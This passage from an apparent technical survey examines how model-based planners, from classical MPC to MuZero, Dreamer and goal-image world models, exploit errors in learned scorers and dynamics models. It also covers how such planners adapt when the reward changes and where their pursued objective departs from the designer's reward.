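Bakshi and Bose derive a bound for a single decision. Let $w_i$ be the weight of plan $i$ divided by an equal share. Without any search every $w_i$ is 1, and if the planner puts all its weight on one of 256 plans, that plan has a $w_i$ of 256. The distance that the search has moved away from equal weights is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (w_i - 1)^2}.$$

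Let $\hat\Delta$ be the gain over equal weights according to the scorer, $\Delta$ the true gain, and $\sigma_e$ the standard deviation of the scorer's errors across the proposals. Then

$$|\hat\Delta - \Delta| \;\le\; \sigma_e\, s.$$

This follows because the difference between the gains is the average of $(w_i - 1)(e_i - \bar e)$, where $e_i$ is the error on plan $i$ and $\bar e$ is the mean error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that average can't exceed the product of the spreads of $w_i$ and $e_i$. An error that is the same for every plan cancels out, so overrating every plan by 100 points does no harm.

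The table works this out for Gaussian scores with a standard deviation of 1 and an error spread of 0.5.

| Search | Predicted gain | Distance $s$ | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on the best 64 of 256 | 1.27 | 1.73 | 0.40 |
| All weight on the best of 256 | 2.8 | 16 | −5.2 |
| All weight on the best of 10,000 | 3.9 | 100 | −46 |

The guarantee covers the worst case, in which the scorer's errors fall almost entirely on the plan it ranks first. It weakens quickly as the number of plans grows, because the distance grows with the square root of that number. Independent Gaussian errors would do far less damage, because the highest Gaussian score grows much more slowly.

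If the error spread is at least as large as the spread of the scores, no choice of weights guarantees a gain. If it is smaller, the best guarantee comes from weights that are zero below some threshold score and rise linearly above it, at a temperature where $\lambda s = \sigma_e$. The planner can check this condition from its own weights, given an estimate of $\sigma_e$.

The bound applies to the choice among plans at one state. A whole episode also includes rewards beyond the 20 steps. On plate-slide, the loss came from those later rewards, even though the choices had a positive total effect.

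Within each task, the measured returns followed a simple curve,

$$\Delta J \approx a\,d - b\,d^2,$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the planner's weights and equal weights. Earlier studies of language models trained against learned rewards used the same scale. The initial slope $a$ is proportional to the correlation between scores and true returns on the proposals. When $a$ and $b$ are positive, the gain peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is gone at twice that distance. For the half-cheetah and the hopper the peaks were at about 1.2 and 1.0, while putting all the weight on one of 256 plans gives a $d$ of 2.35. The drawer and plate-slide curves fell from the start, and the window curve rose throughout.

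### Remedies for an exploited scorer

Bakshi and Bose turned the bound into a rule for setting the temperature. Before the planner runs, someone ranks 100 pairs of its proposals. The share of pairs that the scorer orders the same way gives an estimate of $\sigma_e$, which limits how hard the planner searches. With pairs ranked by true return, the planner using this rule succeeded in all 50 runs on the drawer and all 50 on plate-slide, and kept 94% and 86% of the cloned policy's return, respectively. With the scorer trained on human labels, the rule switched the search off.

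The rule is safe largely because it searches so little. It never improved on the cloned policy in these two tasks, and on the window task more search would have done better. Also, nobody can rank pairs by true return on a real robot. When the person who had labelled the training data ranked the 100 pairs, the rule allowed too much search, and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other author's rankings, it opened in all 10. Comparing the scorer with the labeller's rankings can't reveal errors that the two share.

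Penalising disagreement in an ensemble of five scorers gave mixed results. On the drawer task with synthetic labels, the penalty raised the return under hard search from 504 to 801. With human labels, the drawer opened in 1 of 10 runs, because all five scorers had learned the same mistake from the same data.

New labels worked better when they came from the planner's own episodes. Bakshi and Bose trained a scorer on 250 pairs, ran the planner with it, and labelled another 250 pairs from the resulting episodes. Hard search then reached 834, compared with 504 for 500 labels from the original recordings. Adding the ensemble penalty raised this to 975, above the cloned policy's 898. PlaNet gets the same correction by collecting episodes with its own planner, but here a labeller has to judge the new pairs each time. The labels in this test came from the program, and most figures in the study rest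 on 10 or 20 simulated runs.

### Scoring plans by distance to a goal image

Some recent world models learn no reward at all. In DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2-AC and LeWM (short for LeWorldModel), the designer supplies an image of the desired outcome. An encoder turns this image into a latent state $z_g$, the dynamics model predicts the latent state $\hat z_H$ at the end of each plan, and the planner looks for the plan with the smallest distance between them, such as

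$$\|\hat z_H - z_g\|^2.$$

DINO-WM uses an encoder that other researchers had trained on images, V-JEPA 2-AC uses one trained on video, and LeWM trains its encoder together with the dynamics. In each case, the designer picks the goal, but training determines which states count as close to it.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* how much planning depends on that measure of distance. LeWM succeeded in 7.0% of episodes on TwoRoom, where an agent has to reach a distant point, often through a doorway in a wall. A linear readout could recover the agent's position from the latent state to within about two pixels. But position made up less than 1% of the squared distance between predicted and goal states, so differences irrelevant to the task dominated the score.

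On a related set of TwoRoom problems, planning with the full distance succeeded in 1.7% of episodes. Li and colleagues then split the distance into the part that encodes position and the rest. Planning with the position part alone succeeded in 90.8% of episodes, and planning with the rest alone succeeded in 1.7%. More than tripling the number of plans and doubling the number of CEM rounds raised the success rate for the full distance only to 2.5%. Unlike the drawer scorer, the full distance was nearly useless for choosing a route with either amount of search.

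Their repair left the encoder, dynamics and planner unchanged. A small network learned to estimate how many steps had separated two latent states in recorded episodes, and the planner minimised this estimate instead of the distance. Success on the first set of problems rose from 7.0% to 96.7%, with the same goal images. The same network trained on shuffled step counts scored 0%.

The new measure works only where the recordings cover the route. It failed when the recordings contained few passages through the doorway and when Li and colleagues rotated the wall. On PushT, where the agent must push an object into place, a similar measure trained on the true task state raised success only from 40.0% to 52.7% for goals 50 steps away.

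Goals can also be too far away for a short plan. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) tested planners that predict five control steps ahead on 16 robot-arm tasks that take an expert 16 to 53 steps. The models reliably ranked the expert's actions above random ones only when the target image was five to ten steps away. A predictor with 81 times as many parameters did no better.

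To find out whether prediction was the problem, they replaced the model with the real simulator and measured the true distance of the hand and the objects from the target. The planner succeeded in 92% of attempts when the target was five steps ahead, but in 41% when it was 20 steps ahead, about the same as the learned model's 40%. So even with perfect prediction, distance to a far target was a poor guide to the next five steps. Reaching the target may require a detour, such as moving the hand around an object, which can increase the distance at first.

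In MPC terms, the distance to the goal image is the terminal cost, but it doesn't measure the effort still needed to reach the goal. The step-count network that Li and colleagues trained is closer to a value function, which may explain why it worked so well.

Alrasheed and colleagues tried two other solutions. Predicting 30 steps ahead instead of five raised success from 30% to 52% with six times the computation, or to 47% with the same computation. Giving the planner a new target image every five steps raised success to 76%, but these images came from an expert's solution of the same episode. They also tested V-JEPA 2-AC on recordings of a real robot that differed from its training data. It favoured the recorded actions when the target was one step away and was close to chance at ten steps.

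### A longer search that loses the solution

In some tasks, the planner finds a solution using the distance, then replaces that solution with a worse plan as it searches further. Tian, Wen and Li (2026) observed this in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* by executing the planner's current plan after every CEM iteration. The title compares such plans to adversarial examples, which are images optimised until a classifier labels them confidently but wrongly.

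Their clearest case was DINO-WM on Wall, another task with two rooms and a door. Over 148 problems, the success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 iterations, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost fell throughout. Within 30 iterations, CEM had found a working plan for 122 of the problems, but its final plan failed on 64 of them. Wherever Tian and colleagues could compare a working plan with the failing one that replaced it, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost.

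At iteration 10, on average 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two plans also appeared in their true costs. At iteration 20, only 44% did. Early on, CEM removes plans with high true costs. The remaining plans are more alike, so the model's errors account for most of the differences in their predicted costs.

The errors on Wall came from a mismatch in the training data. The images showed the agent moving two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions recorded only one. The model learned both and underestimated by half how far an action moves the agent. CEM found plans with oversized actions that exploited this error. After Tian and colleagues retrained the model on corrected positions, the success rate of the final plan rose to 0.82. Wall is therefore an unusually bad case, although its validation loss had looked normal.

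LeWM's final plans for moving a cube with a robot arm failed on 16% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. Limiting the actions to the range of the training data didn't change that share, so a flaw in the data doesn't explain everything.

On Wall, the model's predicted cost separated failing plans from working ones no better than chance. Distance from the training data didn't identify the failing plans either, because the search had found plans whose predicted end state looked like an ordinary image of the goal.

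Tian and colleagues therefore checked whether the actions in each plan matched its predicted states, which they call a round-trip check. They trained a small network on the recordings to infer the action that led from one latent state to the next. During planning, this network infers the actions from the predicted states. If a plan calls for a move of ten units but the predicted states imply a move of five, the plan gets a penalty.

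The models predict one latent state for every five actions, and many sequences of five lead to the same place. Going left and then right ends where going right and then left does. The network therefore reads back only the sum of the five actions, and the planner minimises

$$\tilde c(a) = \hat c(a) + \beta\,\frac{\sigma(\hat c)}{\sigma(r)}\, r(a),$$

where $\hat c$ is the predicted cost and $r$ the average squared mismatch between the planned sums and those read back. The ratio of standard deviations over the current candidates puts the two terms on the same scale, and the designer chooses $\beta$.

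The check raised success on Wall after 30 iterations from 0.39 to 0.76. Stopping CEM at its best iteration would have given 0.56, and penalising disagreement among five models gave 0.61. On the cube task, the check raised success from 0.64 to 0.79. It added at most 3.1% to the planning time and didn't require retraining the world model. It tests only whether a plan's actions fit its predicted states, so it can't correct a poor measure of distance like the one in TwoRoom.

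Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, give a similar example from PushT. LeWM's predicted cost was 4.40 for the actions CEM found and 4.75 for the expert's, but CEM's largest action was 2.3 times the expert's. Their own planner adds a second comparison with the goal, made after decoding the predicted end state into physical quantities. It raised average success on four tasks from 77.5% to 94.8%, but it also used a different optimiser and started from plans proposed by a network trained on expert data. In a smaller test, these other changes alone raised success from 77.0% to 91.0%, and adding the second comparison raised it to 96.5%. Starting near the expert's plans and limiting the actions may therefore have mattered more than the second comparison.

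### Where more search did little harm

Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved at some iteration. The other six lost at most 8%, and DINO-WM lost none on PushT or in a maze. The round-trip check brought no significant gain for these six, and the success rate of one fell from 0.67 to 0.52.

Replanning also hides or repairs many of the failures. The standard test on Wall stops CEM after 10 iterations, before its plans deteriorate, and lets the agent plan again from where it ends up. After two plans, success was 0.88 without the check and 0.89 with it. On the cube task, the check raised success from 0.70 to 0.81 even with replanning.

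*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) provides further evidence against a simple rule. A simulated robot had to reach goals without touching hazards, using a model trained only on recordings. One planner ran a small MPPI search, then refined the result by repeatedly solving a simplified version of the problem around the current plan. Younger compared it with MPPI and CEM searches that drew 128 times as many sequences. The model overestimated the return for every planner, but by no more for the planner with the extra refinement than for the others.

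Younger trained the terminal value only on actions in the recordings and limited how sharply most of the networks could respond to their inputs. These choices may have helped, since they leave less room for isolated overrated plans. The study covers two tasks, with one trained model per setting.

A learned safety measure also worked as a warning in Younger's experiments. A network estimated the distance to the nearest hazard, and the planners tried to keep a margin of at least 0.1 metres. A collision followed within the planning horizon in 0.04% of steps where the plan met this constraint in the model, compared with 3% of steps where it didn't. The network's estimates remained informative even though the planners were searching for plans that met the constraint.

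## What each system must relearn when the reward changes

The systems described so far combine hand-written and learned parts differently, and most leave some parts out. The table describes their standard versions.

| Part | Classical MPC | PETS | PlaNet | TD-MPC2 | MuZero | Dreamer | Goal-image planners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Hand-written | Hand-written | Learned | Learned | Learned | Learned | Learned |
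| Dynamics | Hand-written or learned | Learned | Learned | Learned | Learned | Learned | Learned |
| Stage reward | Hand-written | Hand-written | Learned | Learned | Learned | Learned | Absent |
| Terminal value | Hand-written or absent | Absent | Absent | Learned | Learned | Learned | Learned |
| Constraints on the state | Hand-written | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Action proposals | Absent | Absent | Absent | Learned | Learned | Learned | Absent |
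| Optimiser | Hand-written | Hand-written | Hand-written | Hand-written | Hand-written | Hand-written in training, absent at run time | Hand-written |

The number of learned parts rises from one in PETS to three in PlaNet and five in TD-MPC2, MuZero and Dreamer. Dreamer executes the actor's proposed action directly. The table lists the terminal value of goal-image planners as learned because their distance formula compares learned latent states.

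### Constraints

None of the systems with a learned world model has a hard constraint on the state, though limits on actions are easier to keep because a planner can avoid proposing forbidden ones. To keep a room below 24 °C, a designer has to penalize higher temperatures in the reward or end the episode when they occur. A later change to the reward can then make the limit ineffective. A penalty of 10 is enough if the controller can gain at most 5 by exceeding 24 °C, but not if a new reward lets it gain 20.

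Younger explains that sampling planners such as CEM and MPPI handle constraints poorly because the constraint doesn't direct the search. They can only penalise or reject plans they have already sampled. If half of all random actions keep a robot safe at each step, about one in a thousand random ten-step plans is safe, and about one in a million twenty-step plans.

Younger's own planner restores the constraint. Let $h(z)$ be the predicted distance to the nearest hazard, minus a safety margin. Every step of the plan has to satisfy

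$$h(z_{k+1}) \ge 0.95\, h(z_k).$$

When the robot is one metre outside the margin, it may move at most 5 cm closer in the next step, and this limit falls to zero at the margin. The planner also reports when it has found no plan that meets the condition. It had fewer violations than MPPI and CEM, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The condition applies to predicted states, so a wrong model can still lead to a collision. Reiter and colleagues describe classical guarantees as relative to a particular model, so those guarantees have the same limit. Younger's network learns from measured distances, not rewards, so a new reward doesn't make its training targets wrong.

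### Which parts go out of date

If the designer changes the reward but the machine and its surroundings stay the same, then in principle only the parts that depend on the reward should need replacing. Zhu makes this split explicit by assigning the dynamics to the environment and the reward to the task.

In classical MPC, the designer edits the stage cost and recalculates the terminal cost if there is one. In PETS, the designer only has to edit the reward formula. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) lists the need for this formula as a limitation of PETS. It is a limitation when nobody has the formula, but it helps when the reward changes because PETS has no learned reward model to retrain.

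When the reward changes, PlaNet must relearn its reward head, and its planner uses the new reward as soon as the head has learned it. Dreamer must also retrain its critic and actor, so correcting the reward head doesn't change its behaviour until the actor has trained on new imagined rollouts. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* notes that, in theory, this retraining needs no new interaction with the environment if the reward model is reasonable and the data cover the relevant states and actions well.

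TD-MPC2 has the same three outdated networks, but once its reward head is corrected, its planner uses the new rewards within its three-step horizon. The old critic still scores everything beyond those three steps. In MuZero, the reward, value and policy predictions are all out of date, and the old policy keeps directing most of the search towards actions that were good under the old reward. In PL-MPC, a variant of TD-MPC2 by Boyalakuntla and colleagues, the weights that decide which episodes the actor imitates most would also come from the old reward.

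A goal-image planner needs only a new image when the reward changes, but many rewards, such as a charge for electricity, don't correspond to any single image.

### An old terminal cost in the heated room

Suppose the designer lowers the heated room's target from 21 to 18 °C. The controller plans one step ahead and adds a terminal cost of 5 for every degree between the temperature reached and 21 °C. This terminal cost worked well for the old target and kept the room cycling through 20, 22 and 21 °C. The designer updates the stage cost but not the terminal cost. At 19 °C, the controller compares two actions.

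| Action | Temperature reached | New stage cost | Old terminal cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 21 | 9 + 2 = 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Leave off | 18 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

The controller heats, although the new stage costs without the terminal cost are 11 for heating and 0 for leaving the heater off. The room then cools to 20 and then 19 °C before the heater comes on again, so it never reaches 18 °C. Each three-step cycle has a real cost of 16. With a terminal cost measured from 18 °C, the room would cycle through 18, 17 and 19 °C at a cost of 4 per cycle.

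A controller with no terminal cost would also find the lower-cost cycle, so here an outdated terminal cost is worse than none. That isn't true in general, since the unstable system in the discussion of terminal costs diverges without one.

Planning two steps ahead fixes the problem in this room even with the old terminal cost. From 19 °C, the best plan that begins with heating has a cost of 20, compared with 11 for "off, on". A longer horizon includes more of the new reward in the score, but the number of steps needed depends on how strongly the old terminal value favours the wrong states.

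### A latent state shaped by the old reward

Replacing the reward, value and policy networks may not be enough if the latent state lacks the information the new ones need. *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (Tamassia, De Smet and Marra, 2026) argues that the representations learned by MuZero and TD-MPC2 may depend fully on the training rewards, while Dreamer's may depend on them partially.

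Suppose the heating controller reads its thermometer through a camera that also shows whether anyone is home. The old reward depended only on temperature and electricity, so a MuZero-style model could predict it perfectly from a latent state that didn't record whether anyone was home. If the new reward counts warmth only when someone is home, no reward head can compute it from that state. The encoder has to learn to represent whether anyone is home, and the dynamics model has to learn how that changes.

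PlaNet and Dreamer are safer in this respect because their latent states also have to reconstruct the image. TD-MPC2 falls in between because its latent state also has to predict the next latent state, but can do that without representing the people.

Retraining the encoder can also affect every other network, because they all take the latent state as input. If the encoder starts to represent the room differently, an actor or critic trained on the old representation may stop working even where the reward hasn't changed.

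A new reward also changes which states the controller visits. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that training a model only on value targets does nothing to keep it accurate once the policy drifts. These arguments are based on the training losses, and a particular network may retain more information than its loss requires.

### A test with two goals

van Seijen and colleagues designed a test to measure how far a small change in reward spreads through what a system has learned. They call it Local Change Adaptation (LoCA). The environment has two end points, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. Reaching T1 earns 4 points and reaching T2 earns 2, with nothing in between. The test then proceeds as follows.

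1. The system trains on the whole environment until it has learned to head for T1 from most places.
2. The reward at T1 falls from 4 to 1. The system trains only in a small zone around T1, which it can't leave, so it experiences the new reward but never revisits the rest of the environment.
3. The system trains on the whole environment again, and the experimenters regularly test whether it reaches T2 from the middle.

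A system with an accurate model should head for T2 from the start of the third phase. It has seen that T1 is now worth 1 and has had no reason to change its estimate for T2. The *LoCA regret* measures how far it falls short:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_i (1 - f_i)\,\Delta,$$

where $f_i$ is the share of episodes that reach T2 in test $i$, and $\Delta$ is the number of training steps between tests. If the tests come every 1,000 steps and the shares are 0, 0.5 and then always 1, the regret is 1,500.

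In a small grid world, a method that learned a table of transitions and rewards and planned thoroughly with it had a regret of 0, even when it learned ten times more slowly. A method that used the same kind of model but updated only the value of its current state had a regret of 1,720, and the model-free method Sarsa had a regret of 14,920.

In a separate comparison, models that predict several steps at once did much worse. Regret rose from 1,680 for a one-step model to 24,870 for a two-step model and 34,770 for a five-step model. A two-step prediction assumes that the second action follows the policy used during training, so outside the zone the model keeps predicting the results of a policy that heads for T1.

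van Seijen and colleagues then tested MuZero on Mountain Car, where an underpowered cart has to build up speed to climb a hill. T1 was the top of the hill and T2 was the bottom, at almost zero speed. They varied how much random exploration the search added to the policy's suggestions.

| Method | Regret when learning the new task from scratch | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| Sarsa | 12,550 | 7,300 |
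| MuZero, 10% exploration | 20,860 | 5,930 |
| MuZero, 20% exploration | 15,210 | 2,240 |
| MuZero, 40% exploration | 19,420 | 4,350 |

MuZero's earlier training clearly helped, but even with the best setting, its loss in performance was equivalent to failing completely for 2,240 steps, although only one reward had changed. Doubling the number of simulations made little difference. PlaNet couldn't learn the original task, probably because reaching either end point took 80 to 120 steps, so its ability to adapt wasn't tested.

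### PlaNet and DreamerV2 in the same test

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, simplified the test by comparing each system's return with the best achievable return while the system was still training in the zone around T1. A system passes if it comes close to the best return in both the first and second phases. Further training on the whole environment isn't needed to judge a system, because even model-free methods can adapt there.

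In one test, PlaNet and DreamerV2 used camera images to control a simulated two-joint arm that had to reach one of two targets. PlaNet's planner searched more than usual, evaluating 4,000 sequences of 50 actions in each of 25 rounds. Both systems learned the original task, but neither adapted to the new reward.

The cause was the replay buffer, which stores the recorded experience a system trains on. When the buffer kept the old recordings, the reward head continued to overestimate T1. When Wan and colleagues emptied the buffer when the reward changed and refilled it with new random episodes, the head learned the correct reward for T1 but gave wrong predictions everywhere else. All the new data came from the zone around T1, so the network forgot what it had learned about other places, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

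With the old recordings in the buffer, both systems also did poorly after they regained access to the whole environment. DreamerV2 remained stuck on the worse target even after much longer training.

MuZero may have a different problem, because its value targets include stored results of earlier searches. While MuZero trains near T1, the targets for all other places still contain the old reward. Wan and colleagues believe this explains part of its poor result but did not test the explanation. The Reanalyze variant might help because it reruns those searches.

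Adapting partially to a changed reward can be worse than not adapting at all. In a grid world, Sarsa kept heading for T1 after the change and still collected 1 point. Two model-based methods had adapted enough to stop heading for T1 but not enough to reach T2, so they mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing.

### Removing only the outdated recordings

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) proposes a remedy that changes which recordings the buffer discards. An ordinary buffer discards its oldest recordings when it is full, whereas the modified buffer discards the oldest recording near the new one once it has enough from that neighbourhood. Recordings of new visits to T1 therefore replace those of old visits, while recordings from elsewhere remain.

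A network estimates which states are near each other. It is trained on random behaviour to give similar outputs for states one action apart and different outputs for others. PlaNet and DreamerV2 train on sequences, so deleting single steps would break the recordings. The modified buffer instead keeps the images and actions but erases the outdated rewards, and training skips the reward loss at those steps.

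With this change, PlaNet and DreamerV2 both came close to the best return in the arm task after the reward changed. DreamerV2 also adapted when the target positions varied between episodes. Its reward head correctly predicted about 1 for T1. With a large ordinary buffer, it predicted about 2.5, and with a small one, it predicted 1 but no longer predicted the reward for T2 correctly.

An equal mix of old and new recordings would produce that 2.5, since a regression trained on equal numbers of 4s and 1s predicts their average. T2 is worth 2, so the planner still prefers T1. The prediction falls below 2 only when more than two thirds of the recordings from T1 are new. By then an ordinary buffer may have discarded much of its data about other places. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues saw this happen in a grid world with images, where two systems with large ordinary buffers came close to the best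 return for a while, then got worse as the old recordings disappeared.

The remedy didn't change the planner or the networks, so PlaNet and DreamerV2 failed in this task because of their training data. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested only changes in reward, in environments that are easy to explore. Reaching a target took about 25 actions, and they warn that longer tasks may also require better planning. They didn't test MuZero or TD-MPC2.

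In the test, the system also isn't told that the reward has changed, although a designer would often know this. A designer who has the new formula can use it to recompute every stored reward, as long as the recordings contain the quantities the formula needs. That would remove the conflict between old and new data without discarding any recordings. The critic and actor would still need retraining.

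*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) takes the LoCA results as evidence that a learned model and a search aren't enough for a system to revise outdated predictions while keeping valid ones. It also calls the test narrow because the test changes one local reward and resets the environment after every episode.

### Keeping the reward outside the networks

A more direct solution is to avoid learning the reward. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models*, argue that a dynamics model can carry over between tasks, but value functions and policies can't because they depend on each task's reward. Their system learns only the dynamics, is given the reward function and plans with CEM, much as PETS does.

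They also changed the model to prevent forgetting. A fixed random layer turns each state and action $x_i$ into a long list of features $\phi(x_i)$, most of them zero. A linear layer $W$ then predicts the change in state, $y_i$. Its weights minimise

$$\sum_i \big\|\phi(x_i)^\top W - y_i\big\|^2 + \frac{1}{\lambda}\|W\|^2$$

over all experience so far. A new transition updates only the weights of the features it activates. Liu and colleagues report that the system learned a sequence of tasks without losing earlier skills and outperformed planners with deep world models. Like PETS, it needs a state on which someone can define a reward formula.

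Tamassia and colleagues try to recover such a formula when the input is an image. They start from DreamerV3 and replace its reward head with two parts. A network first predicts a few named properties $s$ from the latent state, such as the position of a robot, and a hand-written rule then computes the reward from them:

$$p(r \mid z, h) = \sum_s p(r \mid s)\, p(s \mid z, h).$$

In the heated room, the network might assign 70% probability to 18 °C and 30% to 19 °C. With the target at 21 °C, the expected temperature cost is $0.7 \times 9 + 0.3 \times 4 = 7.5$. Moving the target to 18 °C reduces it to $0.7 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.3$, and the network doesn't need retraining. The designer can then search with the new rule or use it to train a new actor and critic on imagined rollouts. Tamassia and colleagues report better generalisation to new tasks than with purely neural models.

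The new reward can use only properties that the designer chose in advance, and the network needs labels for those properties during training. Without labels, it may learn any properties that happen to predict the old reward, and the new rule would then reward the wrong states. For example, a model that represents 18 °C as 21 °C might earn full reward on the old task because another error cancels this one, then fail as soon as the target temperature changes.

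*Sparse-TD-JEPA* (2026) addresses a related problem without using named properties. Its training data contain states and actions but no rewards, so the networks hold no old reward. At test time the system receives a small set of states labelled with the new reward and must produce a good policy without updating what it learned in training. The result depends on whether those few labelled states are enough to identify what the designer wants.

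Researchers have done more practical testing of changes in the machine itself than of changes in reward. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) reports that a model car needed about 10,000 steps to adapt to a single change in its dynamics, and about 40,000 to move from simulation to the real vehicle. It leaves changes in reward, such as teaching the car to drift, to future work.

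## Where the pursued objective first departs from the designer's reward

A planner pursues whatever its score ranks highest. In the heated room example, the designer's cost formula computes that score. In TD-MPC2, several networks produce it together, and people who agree on how the system works can still disagree about which network first separates its objective from the designer's reward. Much of this disagreement arises because people apply different tests. Answering each of the three questions introduced with the heated room leads to a different part of TD-MPC2.

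| Test | First part that can fail it |
|---|---|
| Does the score rank plans as the designer's reward would? | Dynamics model |
| Does the designer's formula still compute the score? | Reward head |
| Does the score follow when the designer changes the reward? | Terminal value, once the reward head has learned the new reward |

A fourth answer rejects all these tests, on the grounds that reward is only a training signal and was never the trained system's goal.

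### A wrong dynamics model

The argument for the dynamics model is short.

1. What a controller pursues shows in how it ranks plans.
2. A wrong dynamics model can reverse the designer's ranking of two plans, even if the designer's own formula computes every score.
3. Therefore the pursued objective first departs from the reward at the dynamics model.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives such reversals a formal definition. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in a world with dynamics $T$, and let $\hat T$ be the learned model. With the same reward in both, $T$ and $\hat T$ are exploitable if there are two policies for which

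$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\hat T}(\pi') > J_{\hat T}(\pi).$$

In the aged heater example, starting from 19 °C, the actual cost is 5 for "on, on" and 7 for "on, off", but the model with the strong heater predicts 8 and 3.

Under the main theorem, a wrong model is exploitable if the set of policies contains at least one policy along with all small variations of its action probabilities. The theorem excludes models that rank all policies exactly as reality does and models in which every policy earns the same return. In the proof, if some small change to a policy raises the return in reality but lowers it in the model, then a step in that direction and a step in the opposite direction give two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order. If no such change exists anywhere, the model must rank every policy correctly.

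The theorem also covers the set of all policies whose return is within a fixed margin of the best, however small the margin, so considering only good policies doesn't avoid the problem.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* is less informative about a planner like PETS, which compares a finite number of action sequences, because it leaves open when a wrong model can preserve the order of policies by return in a finite set. The proofs also assume finitely many states and actions. A reversal may involve two policies whose returns differ by a millionth, a difference too small to matter to a designer.

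For that reason the study also defines a graded version. A model is $\varepsilon$-exploitable if reality prefers one policy by more than $\varepsilon$ while the model prefers the other by more than $\varepsilon$. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model misplaces at most a share $\delta$ of the probability in each step. No such reversal can occur if

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

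The left side is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter under the discount. It is 10 for a discount of 0.9 and 100 for 0.99. The right side is the safe horizon.

The formula follows from the discounted version of Lobel and Parr's bound. If $h$ is the effective horizon, the model's estimate of any policy's return is off by at most

$$B = h - \frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}.$$

Suppose one policy's true return is more than $\varepsilon$ higher than another's, but the model predicts that it is more than $\varepsilon$ lower. The model's errors on the two policies must then add up to more than $2\varepsilon$. This cannot happen if $B \le \varepsilon$, so solving $B = \varepsilon$ for $h$ gives the safe horizon.

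With $\delta$ at 1% and $\varepsilon$ at 1, the safe horizon is 11, which corresponds to a discount of about 0.91. For the same guarantee at a discount of 0.99, the model could misplace only about 0.01% of the probability per step. Even when the condition holds, the real loss can reach $2\varepsilon$, because a planner picks the policy with the highest predicted return however small its lead.

### Mistaken prediction or different aim

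One objection is that a mistaken prediction isn't a different aim. Someone who drives to a shop without knowing it has closed is still trying to buy something. Likewise, the controller with the aged heater ranks the plans correctly once an engineer corrects one number in its model, without changing its cost function.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves something that seems to blur this distinction. It borrows a definition of reward hacking in which two reward functions, in the same world, rank two policies in opposite orders. It then shows that every case of model exploitation can be redescribed as a case of reward hacking. Let $F(\pi)$ list how often policy $\pi$ really takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. If the model wrongly prefers $\pi'$ to $\pi$, define a new reward

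$$R' = F(\pi') - F(\pi).$$

In the real world, $\pi'$ earns more of this reward than $\pi$ does.

In the room with the aged heater, the plans "on, off" and "on, on" both heat at 19 °C and reach 20 °C, where the first leaves the heater off and the second heats again. Ignoring the discount, $R'$ is therefore 1 for leaving the heater off at 20 °C, −1 for heating at 20 °C, and 0 for everything else. An observer who saw only this choice could say either that the controller overestimates the heater or that it has a correct model and an objective that favors leaving the heater off at 20 °C.

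But the new reward $R'$ only has to reverse the ranking of these two policies, and it fails to describe what the controller pursues at other temperatures. At 15 °C, $R'$ is 0 whatever the heater does, yet the controller heats.

Not every difference in reward can be redescribed as an error about the dynamics either. Suppose one reward gives 1 for each step with the heater on and another gives 1 for each step with it off. The two rank "always on" and "always off" in opposite orders. No error about temperature could produce this reversal, because neither reward depends on temperature. However, any single reversal caused by the dynamics can be described as a difference in reward.

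One bad choice doesn't show whether the prediction or the objective is at fault, but the engineer can find out by correcting the dynamics model and checking whether the ranking recovers. In PETS the ranking would recover, which favours the objection.

This answer is also too broad. The aged heater's model was hand-written, and a misread thermometer could reverse the ranking too. By this standard, the objective departs from the reward even in classical MPC, where no part of the controller is learned.

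The answer is more convincing for MuZero. One network predicts both the reward and the next hidden state, and an engineer has no measurement to compare that state with. The engineer can hardly correct the model's state predictions without also changing the objective it pursues, because MuZero's training never separated the two.

### A learned reward head

The argument for the reward head looks at what computes the score instead of at the resulting ranking.

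1. A planner pursues the number it maximises.
2. In PETS the designer's formula computes that number from predicted states, whereas in PlaNet a network does.
3. The network can return the wrong number for a state that the dynamics model predicted correctly.
4. Therefore the pursued objective first departs from the reward at the reward head.

Bakshi and Bose provide the clearest support. Their planner used the true simulator as its dynamics model, but it still did worse on most tasks when it searched harder with a learned scorer. Because the dynamics model was accurate, the decline came from the scorer.

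One objection is that the reward head is still trained to predict the designer's reward, so a perfect head would match the formula exactly. An imperfect head mispredicts reward, just as a model can mispredict temperature, and more data should correct these errors, as new episodes can in PlaNet.

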